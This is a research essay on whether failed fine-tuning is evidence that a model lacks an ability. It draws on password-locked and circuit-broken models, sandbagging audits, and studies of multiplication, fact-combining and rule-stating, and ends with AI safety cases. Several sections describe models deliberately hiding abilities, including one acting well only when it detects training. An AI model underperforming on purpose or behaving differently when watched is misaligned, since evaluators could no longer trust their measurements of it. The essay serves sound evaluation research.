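Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because its answers are short. The letter of a correct answer carries at most two bits of information and is easy for a model to memorise, while a complete program gives the model much more information about how good its answers should be. The weekday researcher's labels are about as short as MMLU's answers, so by this comparison her 600 examples are a reasonable number, but OpenAI's minimum of ten would be far too few.

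The critique results are more worrying, because the locked model fell well short even though the GPT-4 critiques it was trained on were good. The strong source for this task had been trained with reinforcement learning, which made its critiques better than supervised training on GPT-4's critiques could. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong source's own critiques as demonstrations instead, the locked model came very close to the ceiling. A correct answer is therefore not always a good demonstration, because the model must also be able to imitate it. A researcher with only one set of expert answers can't easily tell whether that is the problem.

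### When the demonstrations are poor

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, whose abilities were weaker than the hidden ones they wanted to recover. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B, probably because they could not copy all its errors. But they often remained far below their ceilings, and more demonstrations did not close the gap.

A model trained on poor demonstrations learns their mistakes too. Suppose the demonstrations are right 40% of the time, and the researcher has set 80% as the threshold for success. A model that could score 90% might level off at 55%, and she would record a failure that the demonstrations made almost certain. The same risk arises when a developer uses an older model to write demonstrations for testing a newer one.

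### Learning from graded answers

If nobody can supply good demonstrations but someone can recognise a right answer, reinforcement fine-tuning is the natural alternative. Greenblatt and colleagues used a method called expert iteration. They had the locked model answer 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers, and repeated the cycle 50 times. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, and they broke ties at random.

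If the locked model is right 1% of the time, one cycle yields about six correct answers, so about 10% of the 64 answers used for training are correct. Training on them makes correct answers more common in the next cycle, and the improvement can compound. But if the model is right only once in 100,000 attempts, the 32,000 answers from all 50 cycles will probably all be wrong.

The results are consistent with this explanation. Expert iteration and a related method recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and critiques. Both did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at the problems. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model to produce random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning had no good answers to reinforce.

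The locked models often reached high scores in fewer steps when they were first fine-tuned on a few answers of middling quality from Pythia-7B than with reinforcement learning alone. The choice of algorithm also mattered. Greenblatt and colleagues found PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, difficult to get working. A team that had tried only PPO might have reported that reinforcement learning doesn't recover hidden abilities.

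A researcher can check for the main problem by sampling a few thousand answers from the model before fine-tuning. If none is right and reinforcement fine-tuning then fails, the failure is almost no evidence about whether the model has the ability.

### Demonstrations of a different task

Sometimes good demonstrations exist for only part of a task. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area, such as algebra, and tested them on other areas. In mathematics, this worked as well as training on every area. It also worked fairly well across MMLU subjects, though results varied, and between programming and mathematics in a model locked on both. Using a different password for each area usually made little difference.

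They also locked a model in every area but one, then tried to unlock it with demonstrations from the area they had left out. They call this not very effective, although their appendix reports that it took about as many demonstrations as unlocking an ordinary locked model. The lock had apparently spread to the area they left out, so using that area did not reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

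A lock on a single task can be much harder to remove from outside. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, and a second team had to find out which were hiding abilities. Two were, both versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The first, Cedar, was locked on many tasks, and training it on a single science question raised its score on a set of computer-security exercises by 17 points. The second, Oak, was locked only on those exercises, and training it on other tasks did not raise its score on them.

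The second team concluded that Oak was hiding nothing, but it had no time to set up training on the security exercises, which require the model to use tools. After the contest, the researchers fine-tuned Oak on one correct solution to a security exercise, and its score rose by about 35 points. For Oak, s was therefore close to zero with demonstrations of other tasks and high with a demonstration of a security exercise.

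### Larger models and harder locks

That single-demonstration result held in the contest, where the models were ten times the size of those in the original experiments. Training on one correct example of the task fully restored the hidden performance of every locked model that Taylor and colleagues tested. The examples came from Claude, a stronger model, and the researchers trained on each for many epochs and kept the best checkpoint.

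*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports the broadest measurement. It covers eleven models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, that were password-locked on multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning closed on average 90% to 103% of the gap between the scores with and without the password. A figure above 100% means that the trained model beat its own score with the password.

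The same researchers then made the lock harder to break with circuit breaking, a further round of training that redirects the model's internal signals whenever the password is missing. Fine-tuning now closed at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since it scored within four points of the original when given the password. This is the worst case for an evaluator, because ordinary fine-tuning mostly fails to recover an ability the model has.

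Fine-tuning can also fall short on models with an ordinary password lock. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 comparison of ways to bring out hidden abilities, tested fine-tuning on locked models and recommended it. Its researchers then released the models. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on two of them in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, and fine-tuning worked much worse than a simple prompt. The table gives average accuracy without the password.

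| Method | Locked Mistral, base version | Locked Mistral, instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 39% | 21% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% | 18% |
| Training a few selected attention heads | 52% | 52% |

The last method trains a small set of numbers attached to attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention mechanism. The researchers chose the heads whose links to related heads weakened most when the model was hiding its ability. With the same number of demonstrations as the two kinds of fine-tuning, this method recovered nearly as much of the ability as the best prompt, or slightly more. So the demonstrations were sufficient, and fine-tuning recovered less because of the usual way of training on them.

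One likely reason fine-tuning did so much worse here than in the other studies is the small number of demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four in their main experiments, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The subject of the demonstrations may also have mattered. Niyigaba and colleagues describe drawing theirs from MMLU, whereas Le and colleagues report that the released models' locks use questions about hazardous knowledge. If the training and the lock covered different subjects, this would be a less extreme case of what happened with Oak.

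Niyigaba and colleagues got different results on the circuit-broken models from the same release. Full fine-tuning brought the base version to 58%, close to the best prompt's 61%, but the instruction-trained version reached only 29%. Circuit breaking evidently does not always stop fine-tuning from recovering an ability, and nobody has a good explanation of when it does.

An average can also hide failed runs. In their main experiments, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to give wrong answers instead of using password locks. Full fine-tuning on four demonstrations raised Qwen3-32B's score on a set of school science questions from 18% to an average of 77% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Four runs at about 91% and one at 19% would give those figures. The actual runs may have been less lopsided, but with so large a spread, a researcher who ran the job once could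 easily have seen little or no improvement.

#### Locks that are part of the original training

All these locks were added by fine-tuning a model that already had the ability, and other experiments suggest that fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes that are easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore compared such locks with locks present from the beginning. They trained toy networks with 18 million weights to apply a chain of simple functions to four digits. Without the password, half of the 32 functions did nothing.

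The networks that learned the lock from scratch needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those that acquired it through fine-tuning, but they all unlocked, and the number of demonstrations was still small. This is mildly reassuring, but we can't assume the same ratio would hold for a network hundreds or thousands of times larger that had learned from ordinary text.

### How strong the evidence from a failure is

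These experiments suggest that fine-tuning is very likely to detect an ability hidden by an ordinary lock, given good demonstrations of the right task. In all eleven of Le and colleagues' models, fine-tuning closed at least 90% of the gap on average. If we treat the eleven as independent trials, the true success rate is above 76% with 95% confidence. By the formula given earlier, if we start with a 50% chance that the model has the ability, one failure would lower it to at most about 19%, and probably much less.

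But the eleven were not really independent, since the same researchers locked them all with the same method. The circuit-broken models show how much the kind of lock can matter. If fine-tuning could never recover one hidden ability in five, s could not exceed 80%, even if it always recovered the rest.

If fine-tuning on good demonstrations fails, that is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model lacks the kind of ability tested in these experiments, provided there were enough demonstrations and they covered the task itself. Failure is weak evidence if the demonstrations were poor, or if reinforcement learning was used on a model that never gave a right answer before training.

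The measured rates are probably slightly too high, because for each task and number of demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues tried three training lengths and reported the one with the best average score on the test problems. They also found that training on the weak source's own answers raised scores a little on two of the four tasks, so almost any training slightly weakens some of these locks.

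Fine-tuning may also teach the model something new while it removes the lock. One of Taylor and colleagues' unlocked models gained 10 points on difficult science questions from one demonstration, although it had no hidden ability to recover. Training raised Oak's score on the security exercises by 35 points, while its password raised it by only 13. In Taylor and colleagues' noughts-and-crosses test, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. A recovery figure near 100% can therefore include ability that training added as well as ability that it uncovered.

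### From locked models to real ones

A model can learn a simple rule for responding to a password, but abilities hidden for other reasons may depend on context in more complicated ways. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that success on a model that is trivial to unlock is not evidence of a strong method, because the lock is weak. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for reasons of their own. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms might do well whenever it recognises that it is in training and still underperform elsewhere.

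Password-locked models are probably an easy case for fine-tuning, even compared with models whose abilities nobody is hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to give strong answers when the password was present, so those answers were easy to elicit. They expect fine-tuning to need many more examples when good answers are less prominent in the model, and they consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate hiding. Chapman's chess models are an accidental case. Nobody had locked them, but fine-tuning in the alternating layout still fell short.

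The reinforcement learning results may also overstate how well training recovers hidden abilities, for a similar reason. The weak source had learned by imitating the strong one, so there were some good answers for the training to reinforce. A real model with a hidden ability might not produce any good answers.

Fine-tuning has now worked on locked models with 70 billion weights, so model size is less of a concern than it was in 2024. Control over the training is a bigger concern. In all these experiments the researchers had the weights and could choose the optimiser, the learning rate and which weights to train. Greenblatt and colleagues trained every weight and carried out around 4,000 training runs. None of these studies measured recovery through a provider's fine-tuning interface, so their recovery rates are closer to what a well-equipped laboratory could achieve than to what a customer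 who controls three settings could expect.

The size of a provider's adapter is probably not what prevents fine-tuning from recovering an ability. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands can close 95% of it. Even the smallest adapters described earlier have far more weights. But the experiment measures recovery against the fully fine-tuned model, so it can't reveal an ability that full fine-tuning misses.

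#### Abilities that no prompt brings out

The most important restriction is that the recovery rates apply to abilities that some prompt would bring out. A locked model has such an ability, in the sense defined earlier, because it performs well when the prompt contains the password. The rates are much weaker evidence about abilities that a model could acquire only through training, and a customer who wants to know what fine-tuning can achieve usually cares about both kinds.

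Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that, before training, a model with a latent ability can score the same as a model without it. They propose distinguishing the two by how much information the model absorbs from its training data. To calculate this, they add up the loss on each training example just before the model first trains on it, then subtract the total loss the trained model would have on the same number of new examples.

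In the weekday task, a model that starts by guessing has a loss of about 2.8 bits per label. If it answers every question correctly after the first ten examples, it has absorbed about 28 bits. That is too little to specify a calendar rule, so the model must already have had most of the rule. If its loss instead falls steadily to zero over all 600 examples, the total is about 840 bits, and the training may well have taught it the rule. *Bits That Count*, which applies the same measure to language models, reports that a few bits from a single example can often recover much of a model's best performance when the ability is already present.

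The measure only helps when training succeeds. If training on the weekday task fails and the model is still guessing at the end, its loss on new dates is no lower than at the start, so the measured information absorbed is about zero. The result would be the same whether the model had no calendar rule or had one that training did not bring out.

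## Three studies that drew conclusions from failed fine-tuning

When training fails on an ordinary model, unlike a locked one, nobody knows in advance whether the model had the ability. In three studies, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models to multiply numbers, combine facts, or explain their own classifications. Each time, the training fell short and the researchers drew a conclusion about what language models can do. Later experiments, some by the same people, let us check how well those conclusions held up.

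### Multiplication beyond the trained sizes

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models fail at multi-step problems by accident or because of a deeper limit. Without fine-tuning, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. To test whether the models only lacked practice, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication. They generated every problem up to four digits by two and three digits by three, about 1.8 million, and trained on most of them.

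The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to write out each step of long multiplication before answering, using problems of up to three digits by two. This model was also almost perfect on the trained sizes and failed on larger ones. They also tried training for much longer, because some networks start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data, which is called grokking. Sixty epochs without written steps cost $50,000 and forty epochs with them cost $40,000, and neither improved accuracy on larger problems.

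"Faith and Fate" concluded that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching them to pieces of calculation seen in training, "without necessarily developing systematic problem-solving skills". Results from the models trained in the study support this. When a model solved a test problem correctly, the partial calculations it required had appeared significantly more often in the training data than when the model got the problem wrong. The model that wrote out its steps was also tested on four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size it had not trained on. When its answer was correct, its steps still contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time.

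Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that errors must accumulate. If a calculation needs n independent steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, it gets them all right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A model completes 100 steps correctly 37% of the time if its error rate is 1%, and 99% of the time if its error rate is 0.01%. The argument is sound if the errors are independent and ε is fixed, but it puts no limit on how small training can make ε, so we can't use it to predict the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

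They suggested from these results that transformers may be inherently limited on complex problems of this kind, and that having a model write out its steps cannot remove the difficulty. They acknowledged that their budget had kept them from using more data or training for longer. They estimated that training on a full set of four-digit by four-digit problems would have cost about $130,000, and on a full set of five-digit by five-digit problems about $13 million.

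#### How thorough the search was

The high accuracy on the sizes used in training rules out a broken job or a faulty grader. The researchers also tried several learning-rate multipliers from 0.02 to 0.2 and got the best results with the largest.

They also tested whether GPT-3 struggled because it splits long numbers into uneven chunks of digits, which could make a general method hard to learn. They trained a different model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by four, with a separate token for each digit. It could not even do three-digit by three-digit problems, a size that was in its training data and that GPT-3 had handled almost perfectly. GPT2-XL's failure must therefore have had another cause, and the experiment doesn't rule out uneven chunks as a cause of GPT-3's failure on larger numbers.

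Above all, the study needed a positive control. The logic puzzles and the third task, picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking neighbours, followed the same pattern as multiplication. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the limit was general. But it could equally mean that fine-tuning GPT-3 on small problems never led to success on larger ones, whatever the task. If they had found one task where it did, such as adding long numbers, the failures would have been much stronger evidence.

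### Teaching multiplication by removing the steps

A year later, in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained a far smaller model, GPT-2 Small (117 million weights, twelve layers), to multiply far larger numbers without writing out the steps. They first trained it to write the steps, so that for 12 × 34 it would write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. Then they deleted the first few tokens of the steps from the training examples, trained the model some more, and repeated this until only the question and answer were left.

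*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method, in which the teacher is a second model that writes out its steps. The student learns to imitate the teacher's internal signals instead of its words. The table compares the methods on GPT-2 Small. Deng and colleagues' own experiments used about 808,000 training problems for each size.

| How GPT-2 Small was trained | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
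|---|---|---|---|---|
| On answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| By imitating a teacher's internal signals | 97% | 10% | not tested | not tested |
| With steps that gradually disappear | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| With steps, which it also writes when tested | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the method in the top row, the model was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples and still reached only 1% accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Someone who had tried only that method would have had good reason to conclude that the model could not do the task. The same network reached 95% when the researchers changed the order in which it learned things.

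The successful method was also easy to get wrong. When Deng and colleagues removed sixteen tokens per epoch instead of their usual eight, training on seven-digit numbers failed. Removing tokens from the end of the steps instead of the beginning did much worse. In one comparison on nine-digit numbers, two runs differed only in their random seed, and one solved the task while the other failed. A researcher with an unlucky seed could easily have given up on the method.

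A customer with a fine-tuning interface could in principle imitate this method with a series of jobs, if the provider allows each job to start from the previous checkpoint. The steps for a nine-digit problem take up 246 tokens, so removing eight tokens per job would require about 31 jobs, and few people would think to try this before reporting that fine-tuning had failed.

#### Why training on answers alone got stuck

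In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked inside small networks to find out why training on answers alone fails, while training with intermediate steps that are gradually removed works. They trained two-layer networks from scratch on 80,800 four-digit by four-digit problems. The network trained on answers alone got about 1% of problems right, even among those it had trained on, and was no better after 60 epochs. A twelve-layer network did equally badly. The two-layer network trained with the gradually removed steps reached 100%.

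The difficulty is in the middle of the answer. The digits of the two factors, numbered from the right, are a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃. To get digit k of the product, one adds every aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k to the carry from the previous digit. The last digit of this sum is digit k, and the rest is carried to the next digit. The units digit depends only on a₀b₀. The thousands digit depends on four products and a carry that depends on six more, so the network has to combine ten products, which together involve every digit of both factors.

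Bai and colleagues tracked the loss for each digit separately. The network trained on answers alone quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then learned the third from the right, and never learned the other four. They describe this as a local optimum, a point where no small change to the weights reduces the loss, although much better weights exist elsewhere. The other training method showed that such weights exist by finding them in a network of the same size.

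The network that succeeded had learned a recognisable procedure. Attention heads in its first layer each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position in the text. Heads in the second layer then retrieved the products needed for the next digit of the answer. The researchers could also read the running total from this network's internal signals much more accurately than from those of the network that failed.

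The researchers tested their explanation by adding a second loss, which trained two of the attention heads to predict the running total at each digit. The network then reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written steps. This is good evidence that the original failure came from the training signal and not from the architecture. A customer with only a fine-tuning interface could not have added this loss.

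Training on answers alone doesn't always work this badly. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM-2B, a model with two billion weights that was trained on a mixture of smaller and larger problems and got 95% of four-digit by four-digit products right without writing out steps. Bai and colleagues cite the same figure as evidence that even a large model levels off below 100%. But a model that scores 95% has learned most of the task, so the 1% in Bai and colleagues' own experiments is probably partly due to their small training set and to training from scratch.

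*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (March 2026), a reply, questions whether the task is hard at all. It argues that the digits are far apart only because people write the problem on a single line. If the products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step uses only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 weights is enough. That model isn't a transformer reading text, so its success doesn't show what GPT-3 could have learned. It does support the general point, also seen in the chess experiments, that how a problem is written can determine whether a network learns it.

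#### What remains of the original claim

A narrow finding in *Faith and Fate* still stands after these later results. GPT-3, fine-tuned on small multiplication problems with or without written steps, did well on problems of those sizes but did not learn to do larger ones. Deng and colleagues and Bai and colleagues tested their networks on the same sizes they had trained on, so neither group showed a transformer overcoming that failure. The mechanism that Bai and colleagues found doesn't explain it either, because their network could not fit its training data, whereas GPT-3 could.

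The broader suggestions have held up less well. One of Bai and colleagues' networks learned to compute partial products and combine them in the right order, which is hard to describe as matching remembered pieces of calculation. Errors also need not build up quickly. GPT-2 Small wrote out 246 tokens of steps for each nine-digit problem, and its accuracy still rounded to 100%. This implies an error rate of at most about 0.002% per token if errors are independent and any error makes the answer wrong. Having a model write out its steps did solve the problem, at least for the sizes it had practised.

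In theory, a transformer can solve multiplication problems in one pass, and Dziri and colleagues acknowledged that the same is true of all their tasks. Their evidence was about what transformers learn in training, which depends heavily on the training method.

### Combining two invented facts

In the two-step experiments described earlier, the failure was even more complete. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports that four models learned individual facts perfectly but combined them no better than chance unless they wrote out a chain of thought. The design of the experiments makes some common explanations of failure unlikely.

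The researchers invented 693 sets of three names: a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-step question asks where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the sets, the researchers trained the models on both facts and on the two-step question, answered once with a chain of thought and once without. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the separate facts and kept the two-step questions for the test. With 30 wordings of each fact and each answered question, this came to 68,580 training examples.

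The models had learned all the facts and had 450 examples of the skill they needed. But without a chain of thought, the two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did not favour the right city at all. Their loss on the correct answers was nearly the same as their loss on answers shuffled at random among the questions.

GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini when answering the questions with a chain of thought. The researchers suspect OpenAI's fine-tuning service was responsible, and they cite a similar result in FineTuneBench, where GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4o mini at using new facts.

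#### Extra supervision did not help

An added loss had solved multiplication, but the first of two kinds of help the researchers tried on Llama 3 8B made little difference. It was based on the order of the model's layers. To answer in a single pass, the model has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace, because information moves only forward through the layers. If training had stored the facts at random depths, about half the pairs would have been in the right order by luck, and the model should have answered about half the questions. The researchers forced the right order anyway by training only the early layers on marriages and only later layers on birthplaces. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

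The other kind of help was an added loss that rewarded the model for representing the spouse's name in the tenth of its 32 layers while it read the question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its accuracy did not improve. As the researchers note, this loss covered only the first half of the task, since it did not encourage the model to use the name to look up the birthplace.

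If they had stopped there, their case for inability would have looked strong. They had four models, perfect recall, hundreds of relevant demonstrations, and two interventions that no ordinary customer could have attempted.

#### Other arrangements of the data did

They then changed how they presented the facts to the models. When both facts about a family always appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered some new two-step questions without a chain of thought. It also answered some without any fine-tuning when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other families. Neither result proves that a model can combine facts it learned separately. If Russ and Showing always appear in the same document, the model may learn to associate them directly, without using Hay.

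The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned in pre-training who created Scala, but no document could have linked him to an invented person. Across 17 such datasets, the model correctly answered about 20% of the two-step questions without a chain of thought. It knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined what it knew. Its actual score was far from good, at roughly a third of that, but it could not have reached it without some ability to combine facts internally.

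The researchers can't fully explain why one real fact changes the result. They suggest that one set of fine-tuning examples teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer and another teaches it to recognise "Hay" in a question, but the model doesn't learn to connect the two. Pre-training may store facts more flexibly, perhaps because the same facts appear in so many contexts. In their experiment the real fact was always the second one, so it's possible that only the second fact needs to be stored flexibly.

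#### How the conclusion changed

The paper first appeared in November 2024 as "The Two-Hop Curse" and suggested that language models lack a general ability to reason internally in several steps. The current version has a more modest title and almost the opposite emphasis. It describes language models as "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning" and warns that experiments can produce "spurious failures" if they differ too much from how companies train their models.

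Fine-tuning on separate invented facts still gives chance-level accuracy, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to add knowledge to a model this way. But the researchers changed their interpretation of this failure after they looked for a different arrangement of the data and found one in which Llama, one of the same models, succeeded.

Tests on real facts are harder to interpret, because a model may have read the answer to a question about a real singer's spouse in its training data and so doesn't need to combine anything. On these tests, the current version reports that leading models still do better with a chain of thought than without one, although the gap may be shrinking as models get larger. The 2026 experiment mentioned at the start also suggests that the teaching method was a large part of the problem, since another way of writing facts into a model raised two-step accuracy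 while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it.

### Stating the rule behind a classification

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested whether a model that sorts texts by a rule can state the rule. The rules were simple, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "ends with the word 'sharp'". Each prompt contained 32 short strings of words labelled "True" or "False", and the model had to label one more. In a separate task, the model saw the labelled strings and had to state the rule in its own words.

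They did most of the work in the first half of 2023 and used the original GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, because it was the largest model they could fine-tune. Training it took several stages:

1. They trained GPT-3 to label strings, using 300 examples drawn from 29 types of rule. It then scored above 90% on 20 of them, and they kept the ten on which it was perfect.
2. They trained it on 500 trickier examples, in which a string might contain a misspelling of the key word, a synonym or an instruction to answer "True". It now scored above 90% on all ten types of rule, for ordinary and tricky strings alike.
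3. They asked this model to state the rule. It failed on all 200 attempts.
4. They trained it on 500 correct statements of nine types of rule and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each type.

After the last stage, the model still scored zero on seven of the ten types, and 5%, 15% and 40% on the other three. Sherburn and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 "completely fails to articulate" those seven, even after training on correct explanations.

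#### Signs that the training fell short

The wrong answers were often close. When the rule was that a string contained "bat" at least three times, the model answered that the string repeated "bat" and contained "bat". When the rule was that a string contained both "oh" and "soft", the model added that they were in alphabetical order. Both answers resemble other rules on the list of ten. This may be because the model had learned to write sentences like those for the nine rules in its training data but had not learned well how to phrase a tenth. Sherburn and colleagues list the small variety of rules as a limitation. The same method might have worked better with fifty types of rule instead of nine.

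They looked for better settings by trying one to four epochs, learning-rate multipliers from 0.05 to 0.2, and 100 to 1,000 examples. The best results came from one epoch and a multiplier of 0.05, the smallest values they tried. An even smaller multiplier might have worked better, just as a larger one might have in the multiplication study, where the best multiplier was the largest tried.

Two other attempts used only the rule about containing a single word. Having GPT-4 reword the training explanations raised accuracy from 5% to 15%, which on 20 test problems means three right answers instead of one. Including worked examples of reasoning made no difference, but both attempts were too small to show much either way.

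Training did help on an easier version of the task, in which the model chose between a correct rule and a wrong one. After training on such choices, its average score across the ten types rose from 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 79%. When the rule was that a string did *not* start with a certain word, its score rose from 8% to 73%. The initial score may have been so low because the model preferred descriptions without a "not". So the procedure could teach GPT-3 something about recognising rules, although choosing the right description may require much less than writing one.

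#### The comparison with GPT-4

Sherburn and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning, by putting 64 labelled strings in the prompt. For each model, they used the three types of rule on which it classified strings best. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time and GPT-3 7%. When given two options, GPT-4 chose the correct rule every time.

This shows that the task is possible and that the grading accepts correct answers. It doesn't show how good GPT-3's training was, because nobody had given GPT-4 the same training. Comparing GPT-4's 72% with the fine-tuned GPT-3's results also somewhat favors GPT-4, since the 72% covers only its best three types of rule and GPT-3's results cover ten.

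It is also unclear how well any of these scores measure self-knowledge. The labelled strings are in the prompt, so a model could work out the rule from them as a person would, without any insight into how it classifies strings. Sherburn and colleagues accept that a good score would not prove such insight. For the same reason, a bad score may only mean that a model is poor at finding and phrasing rules.

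#### An untested explanation

In an appendix, Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but do not test, an explanation for why the fine-tuned GPT-3 could not state its rules. Training it to label strings might only have added a simple classifier at the end of the network, which turns the final internal signals into "True" or "False". The parts of the network that write sentences would then have no access to this classifier.

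A fixed classifier at the end can't fully explain this, because the key word changed from one prompt to the next and the classifier could not contain the rule. Earlier layers would have had to work out from the examples whether the new string fitted, and the classifier would only output the result. GPT-3 could also apply some of the rules before any fine-tuning. It labelled 97% of ordinary strings correctly when the rule was that they contained a certain word, yet after all the training it could state that rule only 5% of the time. It probably had difficulty stating rules from the start.

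Researchers could test the idea on an open model by training only a final classifier and seeing whether the result behaves like the fully fine-tuned model. They could also check whether the rule can be read from the earlier layers.

Sherburn and colleagues also thought it "plausible that we did not try hard enough". Later experiments with stronger models support that possibility. In 2024 and 2025, Evans and other researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on examples of a behaviour that the training data never described. A model trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write down the function's definition, and one trained to make risky choices described itself as a risk-taker. The experiments are not a direct retest, because these behaviours stayed the same throughout training, whereas GPT-3's rule changed with every prompt. But they refute any general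 claim that fine-tuned models can't describe what they have learned.

### Which controls each study had

All three groups published further tests alongside their failed fine-tuning experiments, and each group's tests covered different weaknesses. The table lists each original experiment and the tests published with it.

| Check | Multiplication | Combining facts | Stating rules |
|---|---|---|---|
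| Did the model learn the underlying material? | Yes, almost perfect on trained sizes | Yes, perfect recall of single facts | Yes, above 90% at applying the rules |
| Search over settings | Learning rates and very long training | Some, including learning rate and number of epochs | Learning rates, epochs and amount of data |
| Other ways of presenting the data | With and without written steps | Same document, in the prompt, and with one real fact | Reworded explanations and worked reasoning, for one rule |
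| Open models | GPT2-XL, which failed even on trained sizes | Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | None fine-tuned |
| A related task that succeeded | None on larger problems | Questions with a chain of thought, and questions with one real fact | Choosing between two rules |

In all three studies, the model had clearly learned something from training (first row), which makes these studies stronger than many other reports of failure. GPT-3 mastered small multiplication problems, but that does not show that the same fine-tuning job could have taught it a method that works on larger numbers.

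The two-step study had the best controls, and its researchers revised their own conclusion most clearly. The chain-of-thought questions showed that the models had stored the facts in a usable form, which narrowed the failure to combining them internally. The questions with one real fact then showed that Llama 3 8B could also combine facts internally. Without this last control, the others would have made the mistaken conclusion look stronger, because they ruled out many ordinary explanations of failure.

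Other researchers supplied the control missing from the multiplication study, using smaller networks and a different training method. Their results show that a transformer can learn large multiplications, but they don't show what GPT-3 would have learned from the same method. For the rule-stating study, the closest things to a control are experiments on different models and tasks. The study is still reasonable evidence that a few hundred examples covering nine types of rule were not enough for GPT-3, but it is weak evidence about anything broader.

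## Failed fine-tuning as evidence in safety assessments

Later experiments could correct the conclusions about multiplication, invented facts and rules with little harm done. The same inference is riskier when an AI company fine-tunes a model on a dangerous task, sees it fail, and releases it partly for that reason. A company can set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear operators, airlines and railways already use safety cases. The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which claims that the model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers had until then relied mainly on inability arguments.

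A control argument, by contrast, is that the model could do harm but safeguards prevent it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) does not keep the two kinds of argument separate. Its example of an inability claim describes a system as harmless "regardless of how it is modified or used", but supports this with training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who can retrain a model can usually train it to stop refusing, so a refusal is not evidence that the model is unable to do harm.

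### The argument in four premises

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an example about cyberattacks. The developer wants to show that its model can't help a person without technical skills attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Evaluators can't let volunteers attack a real power station, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. They decide what score would be worrying, fine-tune the model on similar exercises, and test it. If it stays below that score, they conclude that it does not pose this danger. The conclusion depends on four premises:

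1. A model that does badly on the exercises could not give the dangerous help.
2. The evaluators tried at least as hard, and as skilfully, as the people they stand in for.
3. The training rewarded the best performance the model could give.
4. No method that becomes available later will do much better.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Josh Clymer and colleagues, divides the argument in a similar way. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers attach a probability to each claim instead of treating it as true. If each of the four premises above independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. If one were false, the model might still be harmless, but the failed test would no longer show that it was.

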